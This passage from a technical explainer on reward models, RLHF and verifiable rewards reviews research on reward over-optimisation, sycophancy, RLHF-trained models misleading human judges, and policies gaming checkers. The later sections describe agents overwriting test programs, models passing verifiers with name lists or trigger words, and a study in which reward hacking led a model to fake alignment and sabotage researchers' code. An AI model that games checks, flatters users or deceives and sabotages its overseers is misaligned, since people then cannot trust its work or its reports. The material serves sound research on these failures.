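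Averaging also hides disagreement between groups of judges. If half of the judges always want to see the working for the question about primes and the other half always want the bare 77, each answer wins half of its comparisons. Both then get the same score, as they would if no judge had a preference. If 60% want the bare answer, its score is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, training multiplies the ratio of the bare answer's probability to the other answer's by exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58, and the 40% who want the working will seldom see it.

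It therefore matters who the judges are. InstructGPT's judges were about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. Chatbot Arena, another common source of comparisons, collects votes from visitors to a public website, who judge answers to their own prompts.

On questions with a right answer, judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked students to judge whether computer programs were correct. The correlation between two students' verdicts was 0.63, but the correlation between a verdict and the truth was only 0.49. Verdicts correlated more strongly, at 0.59, with whether a program passed the two easiest tests. A reward model trained on such verdicts learns the judges' shared mistakes, and more labels from the same people won't remove them.

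### Accuracy on new answers

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 100 reward models in *RewardBench 2*. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The best model averaged 84.1% across six domains. It picked the right answer 98% of the time when the others were off topic, 85% when they contained factual errors, and 78% in mathematics. When the answer had to follow a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter u, it was right only 66% of the time.

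Malik and colleagues mostly determined which answers were correct using programs, other language models and manual checks, so these figures measure how well a reward model identifies correct answers, not how well it predicts what people would choose.

Reward models with higher accuracy on a benchmark don't reliably provide better rewards for training. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with results when the reward model picked the best of 16 finished answers. But in PPO runs with 17 reward models, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar results if they came from the same model family as the policy and had seen similar prompts. Some of the highest-scoring reward models came from a different starting model and often failed to improve the policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models of the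 time, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after RLHF. A benchmark with a fixed set of answers can't test a reward model on the answers that the policy will learn to produce during training.

### What happens when training pushes the score up

Over-optimisation means raising a proxy reward past the point where the quality it represents stops rising or begins to fall. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Tracking over-optimisation with human judges would take a huge number of labels, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model in their place.

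The researchers used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a "gold" model and treated its score as the true reward. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a policy's answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

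They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n selection draws n answers from the original policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the average gold reward R followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

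The reward starts at 0 and is measured in standard deviations of the gold score. The constant α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. (This β is not the coefficient of the KL penalty.) The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula to results for n up to 1,000, and its predictions held for n up to 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, the reward peaks where its derivative, α − β log d − β, is zero. This happens at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the reward is βd. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.72, which is a KL divergence of 7.4 nats, and the reward there is 1.36. If training continues to 30 nats, the reward falls to 0.82, and at 55 nats it is back to about its starting value. The proxy score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d, so it can't be used to detect the decline.

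Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall in the true score. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the true score and independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing answers by the proxy then raises the true score, on average, by half as much as the proxy score, and never lowers it. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

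One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among a hundred, it was a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so their errors reduced the gold reward less. Proxies of every size did hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

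### KL limits and ensembles

A KL penalty is the usual safeguard, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it only had the same effect as stopping training early. At a given distance from the original policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though they caution that this result may depend on the training settings. A penalty can therefore stop a policy before the gold score peaks, but only if the developer knows where the peak is.

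Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold reward. The win rate rises and then falls as the policy moves away from the reference model.

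Developers can train several reward models, called an ensemble, on the same comparisons and combine their scores cautiously, such as by taking the lowest. If three reward models give an odd answer scores of 2, 2 and −1, the policy receives −1, so training is unlikely to reinforce that answer. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) found that ensembles reduced over-optimisation in a set-up like Gao's. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) also found improvements, but some reward hacking remained because the reward models shared errors. For example, if all the models overrate long answers, even the lowest score is too high.

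### More comparisons and fresh comparisons

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they had no simple formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. With a KL budget of K nats and M comparisons, the largest attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(K, log M)

Both terms limit how many answers a policy can effectively choose among. A budget of K nats allows it to be about as selective as picking the best of e^K answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and, in the researchers' simplified model, provide no information about any others. If answer quality is normally distributed, the best of N answers is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, which grows slowly with N. The best of 1,000 is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million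 is about 4.9 above it.

When the number of comparisons is the limit, increasing it from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the ceiling on gain by about 12%, a factor of √(11.5/9.2). Doubling the ceiling for 10,000 comparisons would take 10¹⁶ comparisons. The formula also suggests that the KL budget should grow with log M, so a tenfold increase in comparisons justifies raising it by only about 2.3 nats.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then recorded the peak gold reward each could reach on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward. A curve based on √M explained 80%, and a straight line in M explained 57%.

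A curve based on log M without the square root did almost as well, at 99.0%, and did slightly better for the same proxy when the labels were noisy. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that returns diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The fitted curves also include a constant, so the 12% follows from the bare formula and was not measured. The researchers tested best-of-n selection and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates the ideal policy, but did not train a policy with reinforcement learning.

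Their formula assumes that developers choose the pairs before they know anything about the quality of the answers. Collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest answers avoids this assumption, and Gao and colleagues calculated the possible benefit. If every new reward model is as good as the first and the distances from successive rounds add up, covering a distance d in k rounds instead of one adds βd log k to the gold reward. In the example above, four rounds would raise the reward at d = 2.72 from 1.36 to about 3.2. This is only a calculation, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short. Each round also requires people to compare more answers.

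### What a gold reward model cannot show

In these experiments, the gold reward model is right by definition, while real labels come from people who can misjudge an answer. For the riddle, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 30,000 was a pothole. The gold reward model scored it 0.55 and the sponge 0.48, so the pothole counts as an improvement under the experiment's definition.

Gold and proxy reward models may also resemble each other more than either resembles a person. If they share errors, the measured gap between them will be too small. The laws therefore describe how well a policy can satisfy a judge when it is trained on a reward model fitted to a limited number of that judge's choices. Even if a reward model reproduced people's choices perfectly, training on it would amplify their mistakes.

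### Length and formatting

People often prefer answers that are long, neatly formatted and confident in tone. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, argues that training tends to exaggerate these features because they are easier to produce than better reasoning. Even a slight bias can have a large effect. If judges choose a padded answer over an equally good short one 55% of the time, the padded answer's learned reward is about 0.2 points higher. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the best policy then multiplies the odds of the padded answer relative to the short one by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4.

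Gao and colleagues saw policies in the InstructGPT setting write very long answers to prompts that called for short ones. Wen and colleagues describe a similar case from 2023, in which a policy trained on a reward model fitted to votes from the Stack Exchange forums began to write longer and worse answers.

Longer answers sometimes deserve a higher reward. The worked answer to the question about primes, for example, is longer than the bare one because it includes the working. If the longer answer is also the more informative one in most comparisons, the reward model can't easily separate the effect of length on the preference from the effect of informativeness.

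The obvious remedy is to penalise length during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that, with DPO, this correction changed how well the policy did at a given KL divergence but did not relieve over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Small models, and models held close to the reference model, relied most on length. The correction may have failed because a policy that can't gain from length exploits some other weakness of the reward, though this test doesn't establish that. Correcting for length only when measuring the results, as Stiennon and colleagues did, makes a comparison fairer but does not change the policy.

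### Agreement with the user

A model is sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear when it should correct them. Sharma and colleagues found this behaviour in five assistants that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had trained on human feedback. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When the user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

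More recent models have the same weakness. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study of seven model families, in which a simple statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led the models to agree with wrong beliefs 64% of the time on average. The rates ranged from 47% to 95%.

To test whether human judgments encourage this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and fitted a model to predict the human choice from those features. The fitted model was right 71% of the time, about as often as the 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. The judges also favoured truthful answers.

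Optimising answers against the reward model for Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others. To reduce sycophancy, the researchers gave the reward model a dialogue in which the user explicitly asked for truthful answers. Best-of-n selection then produced more truthful answers than it did with the ordinary reward model. The reward model could therefore identify truthful answers better than its usual scores indicated.

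The best-known failure in a public product came on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In May, the company wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

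OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, relied on the favourable results and released the update. Afterwards it promised to add such tests and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. This account is OpenAI's own assessment, and the company published no experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

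In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) question how far human preferences explain sycophancy. They point out that agreement is often right, since users make many correct claims. They had a language model grade how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. On a sample of 299 answers, the grader matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

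They applied it to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset with judges from five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often judges preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
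| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and much of it concerns claims that deserved agreement, which is evidence against the idea that people reward flattery everywhere. But the Chatbot Arena users favoured agreement most strongly when someone was wrong about a moral or personal matter, while the Community Alignment judges slightly favoured disagreement. The groups saw different prompts and had different instructions, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to who was judging. Still, developers could get quite different rewards from different sources. Even a small average bias may be harmful, because training can amplify it, as with the padded answers.

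Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative judges and rebalancing the data so that agreement doesn't get the highest reward when a correction is needed, but they did not train a policy on data rebalanced this way. They also found a source of sycophancy outside the reward. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points without further training.

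### Answers that persuade without being right

A sycophantic answer flatters the user's opinion. An answer can also be wrong in a way the judge lacks the time or skill to notice, and training may make such errors harder to spot. Wen and colleagues tested this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning.

In the main task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. People with experience in reading and question-answering then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Both policies had 7 billion parameters.

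The researchers tried two reward models for the questions, a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and a specific one trained on human evaluations of similar arguments. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests, which resembled how students checked programs. The table shows the change in the share of answers that people approved, followed by how often they approved a wrong answer on problems the models got wrong both before and after training.

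| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of answers that were actually correct barely changed, but a developer who relied on these evaluators would have concluded that the models had improved. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs after training, so they weren't making less effort. The error rate rose for at least 71% of the evaluators in each setting.

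On the questions, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but the trained model's evidence was more convincing, for example because it included figures. Its arguments were also self-contradictory less often. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test a student wrote, while the original model's typically failed the first one.

The question-answering results are better evidence about learned rewards than the programming results, because the programming reward was a weak automatic check. A policy that learns to pass two easy tests is exploiting that check as much as any human weakness. All the results come from small models and judges with little time, and Wen and colleagues did not test whether people with more time would have caught more of the trained models' errors. Giving people more time to provide the training judgments may not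 be enough, because the evaluators behind the specific reward model had no time limit.

The researchers tried to detect the misleading answers by training a small classifier on the model's internal activity. This had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than guessing. When they instead rewarded the model for correct answers, accuracy rose and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

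## What does a checked outcome guarantee, and what does it miss?

A reward for correct answers, like the one that made Wen and colleagues' model less misleading, needs a checker. A wrong answer fails the checker's comparison however fluent it is. But training teaches the policy to produce whatever the checker accepts, which can differ from what the developers wanted.

### What a pass establishes

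A mathematics checker has to find the answer in the rollout, parse it into an expression and compare it with the key, and any of these steps can go wrong. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) chose a checker called Math-Verify after examining several by hand. It warns that Math-Verify can still misjudge unusual formatting and problems with several answers, and that parsing the answer key can alter the expression in it. On the question about primes, a checker that compares only characters would accept 77 and reject 77.0.

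If all the steps work, a reward of 1 means that the final answer matches the key, but not that the reasoning was correct. A model that counts 1 as a prime and then makes a mistake in the addition can also arrive at 77 and get the same reward as a model that made no mistakes. Wang and colleagues argue that such rewards encourage models to guess an answer and make up reasoning to go with it.

Tests can prove that a program is wrong but not that it is right, because they cover only some of the possible inputs. For example, a program that stores the three values in Lambert's Fibonacci test and returns 0 for every other input would pass that test.

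Formal proofs come closest to a guarantee. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small core program checks every step of a proof. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. They cite an audit that reported 4,833 faults in five collections of formal problems, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

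### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known model trained only on verified outcomes is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The developers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped supervised tuning because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit the approaches the model tried.

The reward had two equally weighted parts, accuracy and format. The accuracy reward came from answer keys and code tests. The model earned the format reward by putting its reasoning between set markers before the answer, and neither reward scored the content of that reasoning.

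The model trained for 10,400 steps of GRPO, writing 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step. The KL coefficient was only 0.001, and the developers replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the policy could move far from where it began. They capped answers at 32,768 tokens at first and doubled the cap after step 8,200, when accuracy and answer length both jumped.

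On AIME 2024, the model's accuracy with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. A majority vote over several answers raised it to 86.7%. The answers grew longer throughout training, and the model increasingly rechecked its steps and tried alternatives, although the developers had given it no demonstrations of this. Researchers disagree about whether such training adds abilities or makes existing ones more likely to appear.

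DeepSeek's developers decided against using neural reward models to score whole answers or single steps on reasoning tasks, because they had found that policies learn to exploit these models during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated training.

The model was weaker at things the reward didn't measure. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, it scored 46.6%, compared with 83.3% for DeepSeek-R1, which also went through stages with demonstrations and learned rewards. For R1, the developers added a reward for reasoning in a single language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance, so a reward for accuracy alone would not have encouraged it.

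### Random errors

Suppose a checker accepts wrong answers at a rate a, the false-positive rate, and rejects correct ones at a rate b, the false-negative rate. If the policy is correct with probability p, its expected reward is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + p(1 − a − b)

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives an equivalent formula. Subtracting the group's average reward removes the constant a and leaves the factor 1 − a − b, which is the difference between a correct answer's chance of a reward and a wrong answer's. If a is 0.05 and b is 0.20, correct answers earn the reward 80% of the time and wrong ones 5% of the time, so 75% of the signal remains. (Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes the size of the step again.)

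Rewards can still be a useful training signal when most of them go to wrong answers. With the same error rates and a policy that is right 1% of the time, about 86% of the rewarded answers are wrong, because wrong answers are so much more common. But a correct answer is still 16 times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one, so the average update favours correct answers.

According to *Rate or Fate?*, learning slows as the factor shrinks, the policy drifts at zero, and performance collapses below zero. The experiments that Gupta and Joshi review are mostly consistent with this. In one of them, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which leaves a factor of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It reached 75.9% when all the rewards were correct.

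However, the formula doesn't predict every outcome. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards, although the factor was still 0.4. In code generation, false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same factor. In other experiments, random errors reduced performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty, so slower learning could turn into a permanent loss.

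If the developers know the error rates, they can correct for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose a correction that replaces the reward r with

(r − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.05 and b = 0.20, an accepted answer now receives a reward of 1.27 and a rejected one −0.07. Averaged over the checker's errors, a correct answer receives 1 and a wrong one 0. This correction restores the average but magnifies the noise, especially when the factor 1 − a − b is close to zero. A second correction requires only the false-negative rate, which the researchers estimated during training by sending some rejected answers to another checker. With real checkers, Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward.

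### How often checkers are wrong

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers for mathematics on answers from a strong reasoning model. The study treated GPT-4o's verdicts as correct, after confirming on 1,000 examples that they almost always agreed with people's. When a checker accepted an answer, the answer was correct more than 99% of the time. But on average the checkers rejected 14% of the correct answers, for instance because the answer was in minutes and the answer key was in hours. They rejected 22% of correct answers on the hardest mathematics dataset and more than 40% on general science questions.

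The checkers also rejected a larger share of the correct answers from stronger models, because those models solved harder problems, whose answers can take more forms. A checker that works well early in training may therefore limit the policy's improvement later. The share of correct answers a checker accepts also depends on its settings. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the key.

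The obvious alternative is a language model that reads the answer and the key and decides whether they match. These judges are more flexible, but many accept wrong answers too often. The table uses error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected, and the last column is calculated from the formula.

| Checker | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Signal left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, on MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | 90% |
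| Language model as judge, on MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 50% |
| AceMath-7B reward model, on other test sets | 39.2% | 2.0% | 59% |

Tests for code usually accept too much as well. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, passed 15.3% of the programs that a longer set of tests rejected, although on inspection only about half of such programs were wrong. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where models repair faults in real software, an automated search found a fix that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. In the same audit, 62% of the tests written by language models had the opposite fault and rejected the reference solution.

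### Errors that a policy can learn to cause

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two opposing views of how dangerous false positives are. On one view, RLVR tolerates false positives and any reward hacking comes from the base model. On the other, reinforcement learning amplifies the hacking. Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the disagreement disappears once random errors are separated from systematic ones. Systematic errors depend on something in the answer, so a policy can learn to trigger them, which it can't do with random errors.

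Suppose 1% of a policy's answers to each question contain a phrase that makes the checker accept any answer. On a question the policy gets right half the time, correct answers earn nearly all of the reward. On a question it gets right once in a thousand tries, answers with the phrase earn ten times as much reward as correct answers do. Training then makes the phrase more common, and because it works on every question, it can spread to questions the policy could have answered correctly, so the checker's initial error rate of about 1% doesn't predict its error rate later in training.

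In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added such errors to a perfect checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers. The percentages in the table are the study's final accuracies, as reported by Gupta and Joshi.

| Error built into the checker | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% correct |
| Random errors | Slower learning, usually with similar final accuracy |
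| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Slower learning, with similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers close to the right number | Improvement stops early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Improvement stops at 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls to 0.6% |

When the checker wrongly rejected one format, the models learned to use another. When it accepted answers that were close but wrong, almost every answer earned a reward by about step 50, so rewards no longer differed within each group and learning stopped.

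The two words had such different effects because only one changed how the model solved problems. A model that learned to begin with "Certainly" still solved problems as before, but one that learned to mention Python also began to write code and, since it couldn't run the code, to invent the output. Models did not learn to use a word that triggered a false reward only half the time.

Egashira and colleagues also found that a lopsided pattern of errors around the right answer could cause a collapse, while a symmetrical pattern only stopped progress, even with a higher error rate. A plausible reason is that aiming for the right answer is still a good strategy when the checker accepts errors in both directions, but aiming slightly too high may be safer when it accepts only errors that are too high.

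These errors were artificial, but policies also learn to exploit real ones. Huang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter judge to recognise equivalent answers, and on a fixed test set it did better than the model it came from. They then used the judge to train a policy, having it score only the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. After about 450 iterations, the reward rose sharply while the quality of the answers, as judged by GPT-4o, dropped steeply. The policy had learned to output a single opening bracket or a long run of gibberish, which the judge accepted.

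An untrained judge of the same size did not cause this problem, and combining it with the rules raised the policy's average score on six mathematics tests from 55.0% to 57.3%. But when the researchers fed it meaningless symbols directly, it accepted them 24% of the time. They suspect that their policy was too weak to find this flaw. If so, the same judge may not be safe for training a stronger policy.

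Not every loophole leads to hacking. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with the weak MBPP tests in which wrongly accepted programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged. Their share did not grow over 800 steps. The errors were probably scattered across particular programs, with no simple pattern for the policy to learn.

### Lists in place of rules

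Even a bug-free checker can reward the wrong thing if it tests only part of what the task requires. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a short logical rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car." The checker tested only whether the rule gave each train the right direction, so a model could also pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

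To catch this, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and applied the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works, while a list of names fails. GPT-5 models and OLMo 3, all trained with RLVR, produced such lists, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which were not, produced none. Across all the models, 40 lists appeared in the ten easier levels of the task and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini produced none at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at the middle setting and 84 at the highest.

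The models differ in many ways besides RLVR, so this comparison can't establish the cause. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of the same base model, one with the original checker and one with a checker that renamed the objects. The gap between how often the model passed and how often it found a real rule kept growing with the original checker, but stayed close to zero with the other. This is good evidence that the original checker caused the lists, though only for one kind of logic puzzle.

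### Closing the loopholes

Renaming the objects worked as a test because the researchers knew that a real rule should still hold under the new names. Developers seldom have such a clear test, but they can find other ways to look for faults in a checker. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing, or testing the checker with automatically generated outputs, before any training begins.

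The choice of judge also matters. The judges that Huang and colleagues could fool most easily wrote out their reasoning before the verdict. Judges that gave only a verdict were much harder to fool, and when the researchers trained a policy with one of them, that judge's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Gupta and Joshi describe a less complete fix, in which researchers retrained a judge on the tricks that had fooled it. This prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives, but a new search found further tricks that worked 9 to 31% of the time.

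A stronger judge isn't always worth using. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a stronger judge mattered most when the answers were hard to verify, and less on competition problems with mainly numerical answers.

The reward during training doesn't show whether the policy has improved at the task or at satisfying the checker, because the checker's verdicts look the same in both cases. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that even the complete training record, which contains only these verdicts, gives no advantage in detecting wrongly accepted answers. The paper proposes having someone determine which answers in a sample are actually correct and adjusting the updates accordingly. This worked in a simplified setting without language models.

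Using a perfect checker some of the time may not be enough either. Egashira and colleagues alternated the faulty checker with a perfect one. Where training would have plateaued, using the perfect checker once every ten steps meant that it was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required the perfect checker every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the word that triggered the error.

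This evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and most involve mathematics. They found no training studies of checkers for agents that do long tasks, which offer more opportunities to cheat.

### Cheating on tests, and what follows from it

An agent that writes and runs code may have access to the program that grades it, and can then make the tests report success without doing the task, for example by changing the tests. In one set of experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, the policy could overwrite the test program, and two of eight models learned to do so. When researchers first tuned six models on example answers, 1.2% of which contained cheating, two of them began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Most of the models never learned to cheat, so the opportunity alone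 doesn't determine whether a model will.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic asked what else a model learns when it learns to cheat (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*). They told a pre-trained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in additional training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks Anthropic had used to train its own models.

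As expected, the model learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in ways that no test had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers used it as a coding assistant, it sometimes tried to sabotage their work, including the code for the study. Ordinary RLHF on chat prompts made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it acted as an agent.

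Three remedies worked: preventing the model from cheating, using more varied prompts in the RLHF stage, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. With the third, called inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat but did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

Wang and colleagues interpret such findings as a sign that models learn a general strategy of treating the evaluator as separate from the task. The third remedy suggests that this can't be the whole explanation. With permission to cheat, the model learned the same tricks against the same tests but did not become broadly harmful. Whether broader harm follows seems to depend on whether the model learns that it is doing something forbidden. This remedy limits the side effects of a bad checker but does not stop the cheating itself.

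The study shows what can happen after a model learns to cheat. It doesn't show how often models learn to cheat in ordinary training, because the researchers had told this model about the tricks beforehand.

Cheating can also make it hard to measure what a model can do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours, over twenty times as long, if it counted as success. METR did not regard the figures as robust. If training had rewarded the same passing results, it would have rewarded the cheating too.

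### When guessing pays

A checker can also be right about every answer and still teach a bad habit. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. A model that is right with probability p then earns on average

p − c(1 − p)

by answering. This is greater than 0 only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 1, answering pays when the model is more than 50% sure, and with c = 9, when it is more than 90% sure. With c = 0, as in most RLVR, it pays whenever there is any chance of being right.

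On the question about primes, the policy starts with a 30% chance of reaching the correct answer, 77. The expected reward for answering is 0.3 if a wrong answer scores 0, and −0.4 if it scores −1. With GRPO and no penalty, "I don't know" receives the same reward as the wrong answer 78, so training on any group that contains a correct answer makes both less probable. On a question that the policy never gets right, neither guessing nor abstaining gains anything.

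Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks also give no credit for admitting uncertainty. A developer who wants high scores therefore has a reason to train a model that guesses. They recommend that a benchmark's instructions state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can work out how confident it needs to be before answering. This argument is about how answers are scored, and is separate from the earlier one that demonstrations can teach guessing.

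The incentive doesn't determine what a particular model will do. OLMo 3 7B, for example, declined to write biographies slightly more often after training on verified outcomes than before.

Penalizing wrong answers can make a model abstain too often. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small Qwen model on grade-school mathematics with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −c for a wrong answer. The model was right 70% of the time when it answered, so answering and abstaining would earn the same average reward at a penalty of 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. The model kept answering with a penalty of about 3, but with a penalty of about 9, it ended up answering at most 3% of the problems. An ideal policy would still have answered the problems it nearly always got right. The model seems to have learned to say "I don't know" in general instead of judging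 each problem separately.

Another approach is to have the model state its confidence and reward it for being accurate about that too. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues subtract a penalty based on the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. If q is the stated confidence and r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

r − (q − r)²

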